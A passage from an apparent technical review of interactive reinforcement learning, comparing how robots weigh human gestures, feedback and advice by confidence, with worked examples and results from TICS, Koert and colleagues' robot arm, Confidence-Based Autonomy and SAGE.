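| 50% | 1,011 | 1,756 | 2,014 | 24,000 |
| 70% | 3,056 | 18,000 | 3,907 | 160,000 |
| No instructions used | 503 | 393 | 2,476 | 25,000 |

With feedback, instructions clearly helped at an error rate of 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, they still helped in the maze. In sorting, TICS was faster than learning without instructions in more than 90 per cent of sessions, but the worst sessions were slower. At 50 per cent, instructions made learning two to four times slower by this measure. With reward alone, instructions remained useful at higher error rates, probably because learning from reward is so slow that even poor advice saves time. The researchers conclude that TICS tolerates error rates below 30 per cent.

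The margin rule helps explain why bad instructions do so much damage. Suppose ten approvals have taught the robot that a fist means "north". In cell D, where east is best, it misreads a gesture and stores a fist. It goes north and receives disapproval. The task model's preference for north in cell D falls to −0.1, but the other three actions are tied at zero, so its margin is still zero. Under the rule, the robot therefore follows the fist again, even though it now has evidence that north is wrong there.

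If nothing else changed, it would take 11 disapprovals to lower the fist's preference for north from 1.0 to −0.1, level with the other actions. Each disapproval would also weaken the fist in cells where "north" is correct. Random exploration helps little, because ε starts at 0.1 and reaches zero after 100 steps. Even if the robot tried east once and received approval, cell D's margin would rise only to 0.03, far below the fist's.

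The robot recovers mainly because the simulated teacher can see which gesture the robot has stored and repeats the right one until the count is correct. With four gestures and an error rate of 50 per cent, the right gesture arrives half of the time and each wrong one a sixth of the time, so the right one should soon have the highest count. At an error rate of 70 per cent, the right gesture arrives 30 per cent of the time and each wrong one 23 per cent, so the teacher may have to repeat the instruction many times. Meanwhile the robot follows wrong gestures, and what it learns in one state changes the meaning of a gesture that belongs to another state.

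Wrong judgements did less harm as long as the instructions were correct. When 30 per cent of judgements were wrong, sorting took 643 steps with instructions and 4,065 without, and the maze took 135 steps with instructions and 5,681 without. For each gesture, the robot combines the judgements from every state where it has stored that gesture, so random errors tend to cancel out. When half the judgements were wrong, they contained no information, and almost no session converged.

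### Missing instructions and mazes with several good routes

If the teacher gives instructions in only some states, the robot has to learn what to do in the others by itself. With feedback, the benefit of instructions shrank gradually as they covered fewer states. The maze took 60 steps when 70 per cent of states had instructions and 207 when 30 per cent did. Sorting was more sensitive, and rose from 103 steps to 278 when only a tenth of the states had no instructions.

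With reward alone, partial instruction could be worse than none. In the maze, the 99th percentile was 25,000 steps without instructions, about 30,000 with instructions in 70 per cent of the cells, and 67,000 with instructions in half of them. With instructions in 10 per cent of the cells, 219 of the 1,000 sessions failed to converge.

The researchers trace this to cells where two actions are equally good. Suppose north and east both lead to the goal by a shortest route, and the teacher always signals "north" with a gesture. If the robot learns from the reward that east works, it takes the gesture to mean "east". Instructions in cells where only north is right would correct this mistake, but if the teacher gives instructions in only a few cells, the robot may carry the mistake into cells where east leads nowhere. In a simplified maze with a single best action in each cell, the problem disappeared,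 and TICS never did worse than learning without instructions.

Adding feedback also solved the problem, because the simulated teacher disapproved of any action other than its own choice, including equally good ones. This kind of strictness made labels less useful in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study, but here it forces the robot to adopt the teacher's route, which keeps the gestures' meanings consistent.

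### Tests on a real robot

Najar and colleagues also taught object sorting to Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a face. The robot used a depth camera to recognise nine arm gestures as instructions, and head nods and shakes as feedback. The screen showed the current state, the gesture stored for it, the robot's last action and the feedback it had perceived. The first author taught the robot in all 16 sessions, four for each combination of method and state space.

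| Average per session | Small task, with gestures | Small task, feedback only | Large task, with gestures | Large task, feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of training | 25 | 33 | 31 | 67 |
| Steps | 135 | 235 | 166 | 470 |
| Negative judgements | 42 | 135 | 33 | 296 |
| Instructions | 29 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The small task had 72 states. The large one had 864 because the robot also recorded each object's colour and size, which didn't matter for sorting. With gestures, the robot learned the large task within 24 minutes, but with feedback alone it still hadn't fully learned it after an hour. Gestures also reduced the average number of steps it spent in undesirable situations, such as holding an object in the wrong hand, from 70 to 10.

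These sessions show that a person can teach a robot with gestures it doesn't understand at first. They don't test the margin rule, because the real robot used a version of Q-learning that moved the task model's values toward the instruction model's and then always followed the task model. The teacher had also designed the system and could correct stored gestures on the screen. Someone new to the robot would probably make more mistakes and miss more of the robot's.

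### Two confidences from one source

The evidence for the margin rule therefore comes from the simulations, most directly from a comparison with a robot that always followed the instruction model. With perfect teaching and feedback, that robot needed 102 steps in sorting and 38 in the maze, almost the same as the full system's 103 and 39. With reward alone, it needed 1,248 and 9,141, compared with the full system's 1,298 and 3,011. Choosing between models made a large difference only in the maze with reward alone, where gestures are easiest to misinterpret. The researchers didn't make the same comparison with wrong instructions, where a good confidence criterion should matter most.

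The instruction model learns which action is best only from the task model's updates, so comparing their margins does not weigh the robot's experience against a separate source of advice. In cell A, both models gave north a probability of 0.289 from the same four judgements. Multiplying the two policies, as Advise does, would count those judgements twice. If a gesture occurs in only one state, the two models are identical there, and the instruction model adds no information. A mistaken approval also affects both models, raising both margins at once.

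The teacher's gestures do show the robot that certain states need the same action. How sure the robot should be that the teacher meant a fist in the current state depends on how consistently it has seen a fist there. The margin rule ignores this consistency, because a gesture's margin measures only how well the robot knows what the gesture means. A gesture seen two times out of three in a state therefore has the same margin as one seen twenty times out of twenty.

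Najar and colleagues suggest a change that would help with this, though their aim is to let teachers use several gestures for one action or recommend several actions in one state. The robot would weight every gesture it has seen in the state by its share of the count, instead of using only the most frequent one. Suppose it has seen a fist twice and an open hand once. It assigns a 90 per cent probability to the fist meaning "north" and the same to the open hand meaning "east", with the rest in each case spread evenly over the other actions. Under the current rule, the margin is 0.87. With weighting, north gets 0.61 and east 0.32, so the margin falls to 0.29, and a task model with some experience of the state could override the instruction.

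The simulated errors were also random, so repetition could correct them. The effect of a systematic error can depend on whether the teacher makes it everywhere. A teacher who always mixes up the signals for left and right does no harm, because a TICS robot learns from the reward that this teacher's "left" means "right". But if a teacher uses "left" correctly in most places and wrongly in one, the robot learns the usual meaning and applies it there too. Seeing the stored gesture on a screen wouldn't help this teacher, who believes it is correct. If the same person also provides the feedback, the robot may receive approval for the mistake.

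### Confidence in reading language

Recent robots can get the meanings of most words from a language model, so they seldom have to learn a vocabulary from nothing, but they still have to estimate how reliable their interpretation of an instruction is. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) describes a tool that lets a robot reach for an object before the speaker has finished. After each word, a language model assigns each object on the table a probability of being the one the speaker means, and the robot acts once a calibrated probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

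Khan tested the tool on typed instructions containing unfamiliar synonyms and simulated speech recognition errors. After calibration on words the model hadn't trained on, predictions above 0.9 averaged 0.98 but were right only 92 to 95 per cent of the time. After calibration on words from its training, predictions above 0.9 averaged 0.997 but were right 82 per cent of the time, and the robot chose a wrong object on 15 per cent of instructions, up from 5 per cent. A designer could easily miss the problem, because the second calibration looked better on familiar words.

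How much confidence a robot needs also depends on what a mistake would cost. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then chooses to execute it, ask about it or refuse it, whichever has the lowest expected cost. In Derner's example, executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about it costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, executing is best when

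20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

This requires p to be above 18/19, or about 0.95. If the alternative is merely that the instruction is ambiguous, 5/6 is enough. In TICS, a margin of 0.05 is enough for a gesture to control the robot. That margin is reasonable in a maze, where a mistake wastes a step or two, but not for Pradyot's cooking robot when its hand is near a hot bowl.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use confidence in language to set a weight instead of choosing a winner. A driver corrects a semi-autonomous car by turning the wheel and saying something like "stay away from the cones". The car has a numerical weight for each feature of its driving, such as distance from cones. A language model proposes a change μ in that weight, and the system converts the model's confidence into a variance σ², which is small when confidence is high. The update is

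new weight = old weight + (σ²·ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

where ΔΦ is the change in the feature that the driver's steering caused, and Λ is how firmly the car holds on to its old weight. Let Λ be 1, μ be 1 and ΔΦ be 0.2. With a variance of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.93, close to what the language model proposed. With a variance of 9 it rises by 0.28, close to what the steering alone would suggest.

In a driving simulator with 15 non-expert participants, the method learned the intended preferences more accurately than versions that updated the weights from steering alone or from language alone. When one participant said "stay away" while steering toward an obstacle, the weighting prevented the wrong change that steering alone would have caused. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model's confidence is reasonably calibrated, and note that they haven't tested what happens when it isn't.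 As in TICS, the two sources of evidence, here steering and language, also overlap, because the language model receives ΔΦ before it proposes μ. Its proposal may already reflect the steering, which the update then adds again.

A robot can also understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates doubt about what the person meant from doubt about whether the robot can do it. The robot's trained policy proposes several courses of action, and a learned simulator predicts where each would lead. A model that handles images and text then selects the outcomes that might satisfy the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If the model selects one outcome, the robot acts. If it selects several, the robot asks what the person meant. If it selects only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and trains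 on the correction. The researchers report a 30 per cent improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods without calibration.

Other systems have no confidence test. In *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026), an agent receives a set of written tips and learns, partly from reward, which one suits the current state. It acts on that tip for a fixed number of steps and then chooses again. The agent outperformed earlier methods on a game that requires reading, but it always has to select a tip, even when none applies.

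Sometimes a robot can get evidence from a source other than the speaker or its own earlier learning. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's correction as a claim that may be false. In one text-based household task, the simulated user says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent has no idea whether this is true, so accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking the user costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.1, so the agent opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

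In a later version, the agent started from knowledge of where objects usually are and checked only when checking seemed worth the cost. It made 4 factual errors in 308 scenarios, compared with 32 for an agent that had the same knowledge but could neither look nor ask. Cheng and colleagues couldn't establish whether looking adds much to asking, because the agent's total cost was not clearly lower than that of an agent that could only ask. Looking was also unusually reliable in these tasks, since the game always listed everything in an open cabinet.

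## Feedback and advice in one robot, and how accurate people are

The person who taught the real TICS robot had helped to design it. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) had 20 people teach a robot arm, 11 of whom had never interacted with a robot. The teachers could suggest actions and judge them. The robot could object to a suggestion, with a probability that the researchers call its self-confidence.

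### Suggestions, vetoes and ratings in one table

Before each action, the robot announces what it plans to do. The person can name a different action or veto the plan, in which case the robot may propose something else. If the person does nothing, the robot goes ahead. Afterwards the person can rate the action as good or bad. People can also define rewards for subgoals before learning starts, and can rearrange the objects by hand.

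The robot learns a Q-table from reward and keeps a second table as its advice model. A suggestion or a good rating adds 1 to the entry for that state and action, and a veto or a bad rating subtracts 1. The two kinds of input can share a table because Koert and colleagues assume that both influence the robot's choice of action in the same way. With probability 1 − β, the robot takes the action with the highest entry in the advice table. Otherwise, or if the table doesn't rank any action above the others, the Q-learner chooses.

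The researchers describe this as control sharing, which they chose because of Knox and Stone's results. However, a high β favours the robot's own policy here, whereas it favoured the trainer in Knox and Stone's method.

β is also the probability that the robot objects when the person names an action that is not the best one in the Q-table. The robot expresses doubt in an on-screen message, offers its own choice and asks whether that is acceptable, but the person always makes the final decision. At β = 0.6, the robot would question six in ten such suggestions and carry out the rest without comment.

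### Self-confidence that counts episodes

Koert and colleagues wanted β to reflect how good and how settled the robot's policy is, possibly with a different value in each state. In the version they tested, β depends only on the episode number. In their second task, it stays at 0 for the first seven episodes and then rises by 0.2 per episode until it reaches 1. They set these numbers by hand to match the time the Q-learner usually needed to find a reasonable policy, and they acknowledge that β "does not represent an actual self-confidence of the robot".

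So β doesn't depend on how often the robot has visited a state or how good the advice has been. Pradyot's variance and the TICS margin at least depend on the agent's experience. With a fixed schedule, the designer has to know in advance how long the task takes to learn. On a harder task, the same schedule would make the robot dispute good advice before it had learned much itself.

### Making a cocktail with good advice

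In the first task, the robot had to add lemon juice and sugar to a bowl and leave out the chocolate. The task has 648 states and seven actions. The researchers switched self-confidence off here to compare the kinds of human input. With a simulated teacher, correct suggestions made learning up to ten times faster. Correct ratings helped slightly less, since they arrive only after the robot has acted.

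Each of the 20 participants then taught the robot for ten episodes in each of two modes. In the first they could veto or suggest actions, and in the second they could veto actions or rate them afterwards. The robot reached 80 per cent of the maximum reward after a median of 5 episodes with suggestions and 5.5 with ratings, compared with 111 without a person. These medians exclude one participant in the first mode and two in the second whose robots never reached that level.

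The two modes produced similar learning, but people used the second in ways the designers hadn't intended. Most vetoed actions until the robot proposed the one they wanted, and then praised it. This effectively made the veto a slow way of giving instructions, and the median session took 1,668 seconds, compared with 1,041 in the first mode. One participant gave a bad rating to correct actions whenever the robot's first proposal had been wrong, and that robot learned poorly. Others rated how the arm moved, such as where it gripped an object, but the robot treated the rating as feedback on its choice of action.

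The participant who punished late successes would do so every time the robot's first proposal was wrong, so bad ratings would accumulate on correct actions in the states where the robot still needed help. An algorithm that uses a single accuracy figure, like C in Advise, would wrongly treat these ratings as random mistakes that more ratings will correct.

### Sorting by weight when people see only colour

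The second task guaranteed some bad advice. The robot had to put light objects in one box and heavy ones in the other. It could measure the weight through its joints, but nobody told the participants the sorting rule. They could see that the objects were orange or blue, but color had nothing to do with weight. They still knew that the robot should go to the object and pick it up before choosing a box.

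In simulation, advice on those first steps sped up learning, and random advice on the box slowed it down. When β rose on schedule, the robot learned slightly faster than without help. However, the simulated person accepted every objection.

Only 8 of the 20 human participants accepted all of the robot's suggestions. Six refused more than 60 per cent of them, and one refused them all. Several wanted the robot to give reasons. One participant wrote "Me and the robot are a real team now", and another wrote "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me".

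The robot nevertheless learned a perfect policy within 20 episodes for every participant. The median was 12 episodes with suggestions and 11 with ratings, compared with 16.5 without a person. This shows that partly wrong help can be better than none, but it is unclear whether self-confidence was responsible, because the researchers ran no human sessions with β fixed at 0. The scores come from running the learned policy in simulation, with nobody to overrule it. Koert and colleagues point out that on the real arm, a person who kept insisting could still send objects to the wrong box after the robot had learned the right one.

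Bad advice did limited damage here partly because the Q-learner lost 10 points whenever it tried the wrong box, and so learned to avoid it. The sorting rule also made people's mistakes unusually easy to average out. A person who sorts strictly by colour is consistent, but the robot's state records weight, not colour. The robot therefore receives "box 1" for some heavy objects and "box 2" for others, and these entries tend to cancel in the advice table. If most of the heavy objects had been orange, that person's mistake would have recurred in the same state and accumulated in the table. Whether an error looks random or systematic therefore depends on both the teacher and what the agent records.

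A single reliability figure would also be misleading in this task. If a person always advises correctly on three of the four steps and guesses the box, their overall accuracy is 87.5 per cent. Advise would then treat each piece of advice as 7 to 1 in favour of the named action, although the correct odds for the choice of box are even.

In their second session, participants gave a median of 21 inputs about the box, down from 29 in the first, and chose "I don't know" more often. Neither change was statistically significant, though the drop in inputs came close (p = 0.052).

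### Recommending an action or judging it

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured the accuracy of people's feedback and advice on the mountain car task. The best policy for this task is known and simple, which is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. They explained this solution to 20 students with no background in machine learning. Ten then judged the agent's last action with a yes or no key, and the other ten recommended "left" or "right" for the next one. Participants had half a second per step by default, but could lengthen or shorten this time. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired.

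*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later paper by the same group, gives the results as numbers. Recommendations were correct 94.9 per cent of the time and judgements 48.5 per cent. People giving recommendations did so on 47 per cent of steps, and people giving judgements did so on 27 per cent.

In Advise, a C of 0.485 would make "right" very slight evidence that the action was wrong. Yet the evaluators had heard the same explanation as the recommenders. Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused the evaluators' low accuracy. If a key press arrives one step late, a recommendation is usually still correct, because neighbouring states in mountain car mostly need the same action. A late judgement is applied to the agent's next action, and an untrained agent rarely repeats an action. The errors support this idea, since recommenders made most of their mistakes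 in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the evaluators' mistakes had no obvious pattern.

A rough calculation supports this. Two thirds of the evaluators' judgements were positive. If the agent picked one of its three actions at random and the judgements were unrelated to its choice, about 45 per cent of them would be correct (0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3). The measured figure is barely higher. TAMER spreads credit over recent steps to deal with this delay. A method that attaches each label to the latest action would receive mostly noise, even from people who understood the task well.

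The figure for recommendations overstates people's accuracy, since the participants had just heard the solution and only had to apply it. The samples are also small. The paper reports an average of 9.15 steps with advice per person, so each person's accuracy would be based on only a handful of key presses. The difference in accuracy is still far too large to be due to chance.

The evidence that recommenders were more willing to help is weaker. They advised on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037), but in the questionnaire both groups were about equally content with the time they had spent. The difference in the share of steps with advice had a p-value of 0.11. Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of another of their comparisons.

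Accuracy therefore depends on the kind of signal as much as on the person, so a value of C measured with one interface may not hold for another. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) built a robot that chooses among feedback formats, such as approval, correction and ranking, based on how much it expects to learn, how much answering will burden the person and how likely the person is to answer. The robot does not consider accuracy, because the method assumes that any feedback it receives is correct.

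Researchers have begun to build measured human accuracy into simulated teachers, but they tend to reproduce the average error rate without the pattern of errors. The "realistic" adviser in the 2021 paper gives wrong recommendations at random, at the measured rate of about 5 per cent. The real recommenders' errors clustered in the middle of the valley, so an agent that stores advice could keep repeating a mistake there. Liang and Cruz likewise gave their simulated advisers a fixed accuracy and had them comment on half of the steps.

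### A reward button with several meanings

In an earlier experiment, participants used approval for purposes that accuracy figures don't measure. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learning agent with about 10,000 states. Participants used the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could attach to a particular object. The instructions said that they could use these rewards to give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do.

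Many people still tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object she had last used. Fifteen praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of her. This is the clearest evidence, because neither object belongs to a finished step of the recipe, so the praise can only mean "use this next".

The algorithm credited that praise to whatever Sophie had just done. Suppose the robot in the corridor has stepped left from cell 4 to cell 3, and the teacher praises the charging station to encourage it to turn round. The agent learns that "left" was a good choice in cell 4. TAMER's allowance for delay doesn't prevent this, because TAMER also assigns praise to past actions. Such errors would recur wherever people want to steer the agent, and even teachers who know the task perfectly may make them.

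One remedy is a separate channel for guidance. *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025) tested a version of this with 33 people who taught a robot arm to play minigolf. Fifteen could only say which of two strokes they preferred. The other 18 could also mark strokes as examples to follow or avoid, adjust speed and exploration, demonstrate a stroke, and return to a saved one. Over 80 strokes, the robot holed a median of 5 balls in the first group and 26.5 in the second. The study tested all the extra controls together, so it can't show how much guidance contributed.

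### More praise than the agent deserves

Almost 70 per cent of the rewards in Sophie's kitchen were positive. Most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped criticising her because she didn't visibly react. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* cites a more extreme case from Knox and Stone's work, in which 17 per cent of participants kept praising an agent that played Tetris terribly.

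This habit conflicts with Advise's assumption that "right" and "wrong" are equally trustworthy. Suppose a teacher approves of 95 per cent of good actions and half of the bad ones. A "right" should then multiply the odds that an action is good by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, while a "wrong" should divide them by 10. If half of the agent's actions are good, the teacher's overall accuracy is 72.5 per cent. With that value of C, Advise multiplies the odds by 2.6 for praise and divides them by the same factor for criticism, which gives praise too much weight and criticism far too little.

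Overall accuracy also changes as the agent learns. A teacher with these habits is 65 per cent accurate when a third of the actions are good and about 90 per cent accurate when nine tenths are, so a value of C measured late in training would be too high for the early labels.

### Standards that shift with the learner

People's habits also change. Thomaz and colleagues expected participants to give fewer rewards as training went on, but participants gave more, apparently because they saw that it was working. They also stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that this had no special effect. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trainers judge an action against what the learner usually does, so they may praise a beginner for an action but not an expert. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) allows for such drift by comparing only scores that a person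 gave within a short time of each other.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, measured how much the learner's skill matters. Sixty people watched a robot arm place coloured shapes in matching holes, and pushed it elsewhere when they thought it was about to fail. Each person supervised 64 attempts. The researchers told them the robot was learning from the corrections, but it followed a script that, without help, would succeed in either 25 or 75 per cent of attempts. The last row of the table combines the two measured error rates in those proportions.

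| | Poor robot (25% success) | Good robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Wrong decisions overall | 9.0% | 8.1% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse, that people would trust the good robot too much and miss its failures. They now think people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People also missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second.

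The two groups of teachers have nearly the same overall accuracy, 91 and 92 per cent, but they make opposite mistakes. If an agent treats the absence of a correction as approval, the poor robot's teachers would approve one failure in nine, and the good robot's teachers one in 36. Wang and colleagues say needless corrections do less harm because they still show the robot a correct way to do the task.

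A teacher can give only correct examples and still teach badly. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 people taught a simulated learner a rule for sorting cards, such as "red in bin 1, blue in bin 2". The interface accepted only placements that fitted the rule, so every example was correct. But the researchers expected people to favour cards that resemble the rule and neglect those that would exclude other rules the learner was still considering.

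The learner estimates what the teacher believes it has understood. When this estimate differs from what the learner has worked out, it tells the teacher which alternative is still possible. This led people to choose significantly more informative cards. C would be 1 for every teacher in the study, with or without that help.

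## Asking for help when uncertain: from demonstrations to vision-language teachers

The people in the experiments above mostly decided for themselves when to teach. An agent can instead act alone while it is confident and, when it isn't, ask the teacher for an action and follow the answer. This spares the teacher from watching every step. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats who starts a correction, when it happens and how much weight it gets in training as separate design choices. It adds that corrections help only when they are accurate.

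### Confidence-Based Autonomy

Chernova and Veloso (2014) describe an early system of this kind in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, which first appeared in 2009, the same year as TAMER. Their agent learns without a reward. Each demonstration pairs a state with the action the teacher chose there, and a classifier learns to predict the action from the state. The teacher only names the action and the agent carries it out, so these demonstrations work like contextual instructions. The same classifier serves as both task policy and advice model, so the agent's confidence measures how well it can predict the teacher.

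Each time the agent finishes an action, it makes two checks:

1. The distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated state must be less than three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour.
2. The classifier's confidence in its chosen action must be above a threshold.

If either check fails, the agent pauses and asks the teacher for help. The first check detects unfamiliar states. Confidence alone can miss these. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle. The second check detects ambiguous states, where the teacher chose different actions in situations that look alike to the agent.

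The agent sets the second threshold from its own mistakes. It trains the classifier on some of the demonstrations, tests it on the rest, and averages the confidence of the wrong predictions. If three wrong predictions of "left" had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold for "left" is 0.6, and the agent asks for help whenever it predicts "left" with a confidence of 0.6 or less. It would still act without asking if it repeated the mistake made at 0.7. Chernova and Veloso use the average so that a few noisy points don't have too much influence, and suggest the maximum for a more cautious agent. If the agent makes no mistakes in the test, the threshold is 0.

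Each decision boundary of the classifier gets its own threshold. In one illustration, a single threshold suited one action but marked 42 per cent of the examples of another as uncertain, and separate thresholds let the agent classify all of them correctly. The agent recalculates its thresholds as demonstrations arrive, whereas Pradyot had to tune his two by hand. However, the test counts the teacher's choices as the right answers, so it can only detect disagreement with the teacher.

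While the agent waits for the teacher's answer, it keeps reading its sensors. If the situation changes to a familiar one, the agent continues without an answer. When an answer arrives, the agent stores it with the latest state.

A classifier that generalises too far can also be confident and wrong, and then the agent doesn't ask for help. For these cases, Chernova and Veloso added corrective demonstration. After the agent acts on its own, the teacher can name the action it should have taken, and the agent stores the correction with the state in which it made the decision. If a car drives too close behind another, for example, the teacher can say that it should have changed lanes. Linking the correction to the earlier state avoids the delay problem that probably spoiled the feedback in Bignold and colleagues' study, but the teacher has to go back to watching the agent.

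### Learning to drive on a simulated highway

Chernova and Veloso tested the system on a simulated car that drives at 60 mph among slower traffic. The road has three lanes and two shoulders, and the car can stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Its state consists of its lane and noisy measurements of the distance to the nearest car in each traffic lane. A car that never changes lanes is in contact with other cars 30 per cent of the time.

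They compared five ways of selecting demonstrations, all starting from the same 300 demonstrations. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the trained car was touching another car.

| Who selected the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Collisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, anticipating what the agent needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
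| Agent, with separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only as corrections | 547 | 0% |
| Agent's requests and teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The agent with separate thresholds needed less than half as many demonstrations as the teacher thought necessary. But it stopped asking for help while it was still hitting other cars, usually by merging too close and touching a bumper. It had become confident in a policy that was slightly wrong, and the last collisions stopped only when the teacher corrected it.

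The agent taught only by corrections needed about 150 fewer demonstrations than the full system, because many of the full system's requests only confirmed what the agent would have done anyway. However, the corrections-only agent had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full system, and the researchers slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could keep up. In the full system, requests made up 83 per cent of all demonstrations, but corrections made up 73 per cent of the last hundred.

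The only teacher was one of the authors, and the simulator stopped whenever the agent asked for help, which a real car at 60 mph can't do. The results are still good evidence for combining the agent's requests with the teacher's corrections, since each dealt with mistakes that the other handled badly.

### Asking while learning from reward

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to an agent that learns from reward and can ask only a limited number of questions. The agent's neural network produces several separate estimates of each action's value. These estimates differ at first and converge with experience, so the agent asks for advice when their variance is above a threshold.

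Like the variance in Pradyot's Transporter task, this measure can distinguish inexperience from a tie between two good actions. In a gridworld and the video game Pong, the method did better than asking at random and better than a method that gives advice where the teacher's values for the best and worst actions differ most. Da Silva and colleagues assume that the teacher performs significantly better than chance, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

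### SAGE and its entropy threshold

*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (SAGE; Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model as the teacher. This model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is kept frozen, so it learns nothing from the task. The learner is a small neural network trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. It can consult the teacher during training but must act alone afterwards.

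The learner asks when its policy entropy is high. To put entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, SAGE divides it by the largest value possible with that number of actions:

Ĥ = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log |A|

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, |A| is the number of actions, and the sum runs over all actions. Ĥ is 1 when all actions are equally likely. With four actions and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the maximum is 1.39, so Ĥ is about 0.68.

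The threshold is fixed at 0.75 for most tasks, so the first of these agents would act alone and the second would ask. On two tasks the threshold is 0.25, and both would ask. An agent with four actions would act alone on those tasks only if its most likely action had a probability of at least about 0.93, assuming the others shared the rest equally. High entropy, like a small margin, can also mean that several actions are good, as Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge. An agent split evenly between two of the four actions has an Ĥ of 0.5, so it would ask on these two tasks even if both actions were good.

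An earlier version added a random draw to the same measure, so that an uncertain agent sometimes acted alone. Merler, Bonetta and Magnini, in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, tested it on a fixed map of FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The vision-language model always failed when playing alone, but all five agents it guided learned to reach the goal. The agents stopped calling the model after about 18,000 of 500,000 steps.

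The drop in calls does not necessarily mean that the agent has learned the task. Bonetta and colleagues point out that a policy can become confident without becoming competent. When they used a new map in every episode, the variant of SAGE closest to the earlier method scored zero.

### Separate updates for the teacher's actions

That variant could not learn directly from the teacher's choices. PPO is designed for actions the policy itself chose, and it limits how much an action's probability can change in one round of updates. With SAGE's settings, PPO stops rewarding further increases once the probability has risen by 20 per cent. If the teacher suggests an excellent action to which the policy gives a probability of 0.01, one round would raise it to only about 0.012.

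SAGE therefore records who chose the action at each step. PPO updates the policy only from the learner's own choices. For the teacher's choices, SAGE uses behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to make the same choice in that state. The critic learns from every step, because the reward is valid whoever chose the action.

SAGE can also give more weight to advice that worked out well. The weight is e^(Â/τ), capped at 20, where Â estimates how much better the action was than the critic predicted and τ is 0.5. An action that did 0.5 better than predicted gets a weight of 2.7, and one that did 0.5 worse gets 0.37. Because the weight is always positive, the learner copies even harmful advice a little, and PPO can penalise a bad action only after the learner has chosen it itself.

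Without cloning, SAGE did badly on every task where the researchers tested this, even when a rule-based program supplied the right actions. The weighting made no consistent difference.

### Results on seven tasks

Besides FrozenLake, the tasks included EZPoints, where the agent uses the numbers on two cards to build a formula equal to 12, and CardMaze, where it has to pick the card of the right suit five times in a row. In three small gridworlds, the agent has to fetch an object (Fetch), go to a particular door (GoToDoor) or get past lava (LavaGap). ALFWorld simulates household chores.

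The table shows the best return each run reached when the learner acted alone, averaged over three runs. The teacher was Qwen3.5, except on ALFWorld, where it was Gemma 3. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or about 40,000 on ALFWorld.

| Task | PPO without a teacher | Vision-language model alone | SAGE | SAGE with rule-based teacher | Steps with a call to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.697 | 1.7% |
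| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 1.2% |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.663 | 13.3% |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.456 | 2.7% |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.268 | 1.5% |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.945 | 2.0% |
| ALFWorld | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 26.9% |

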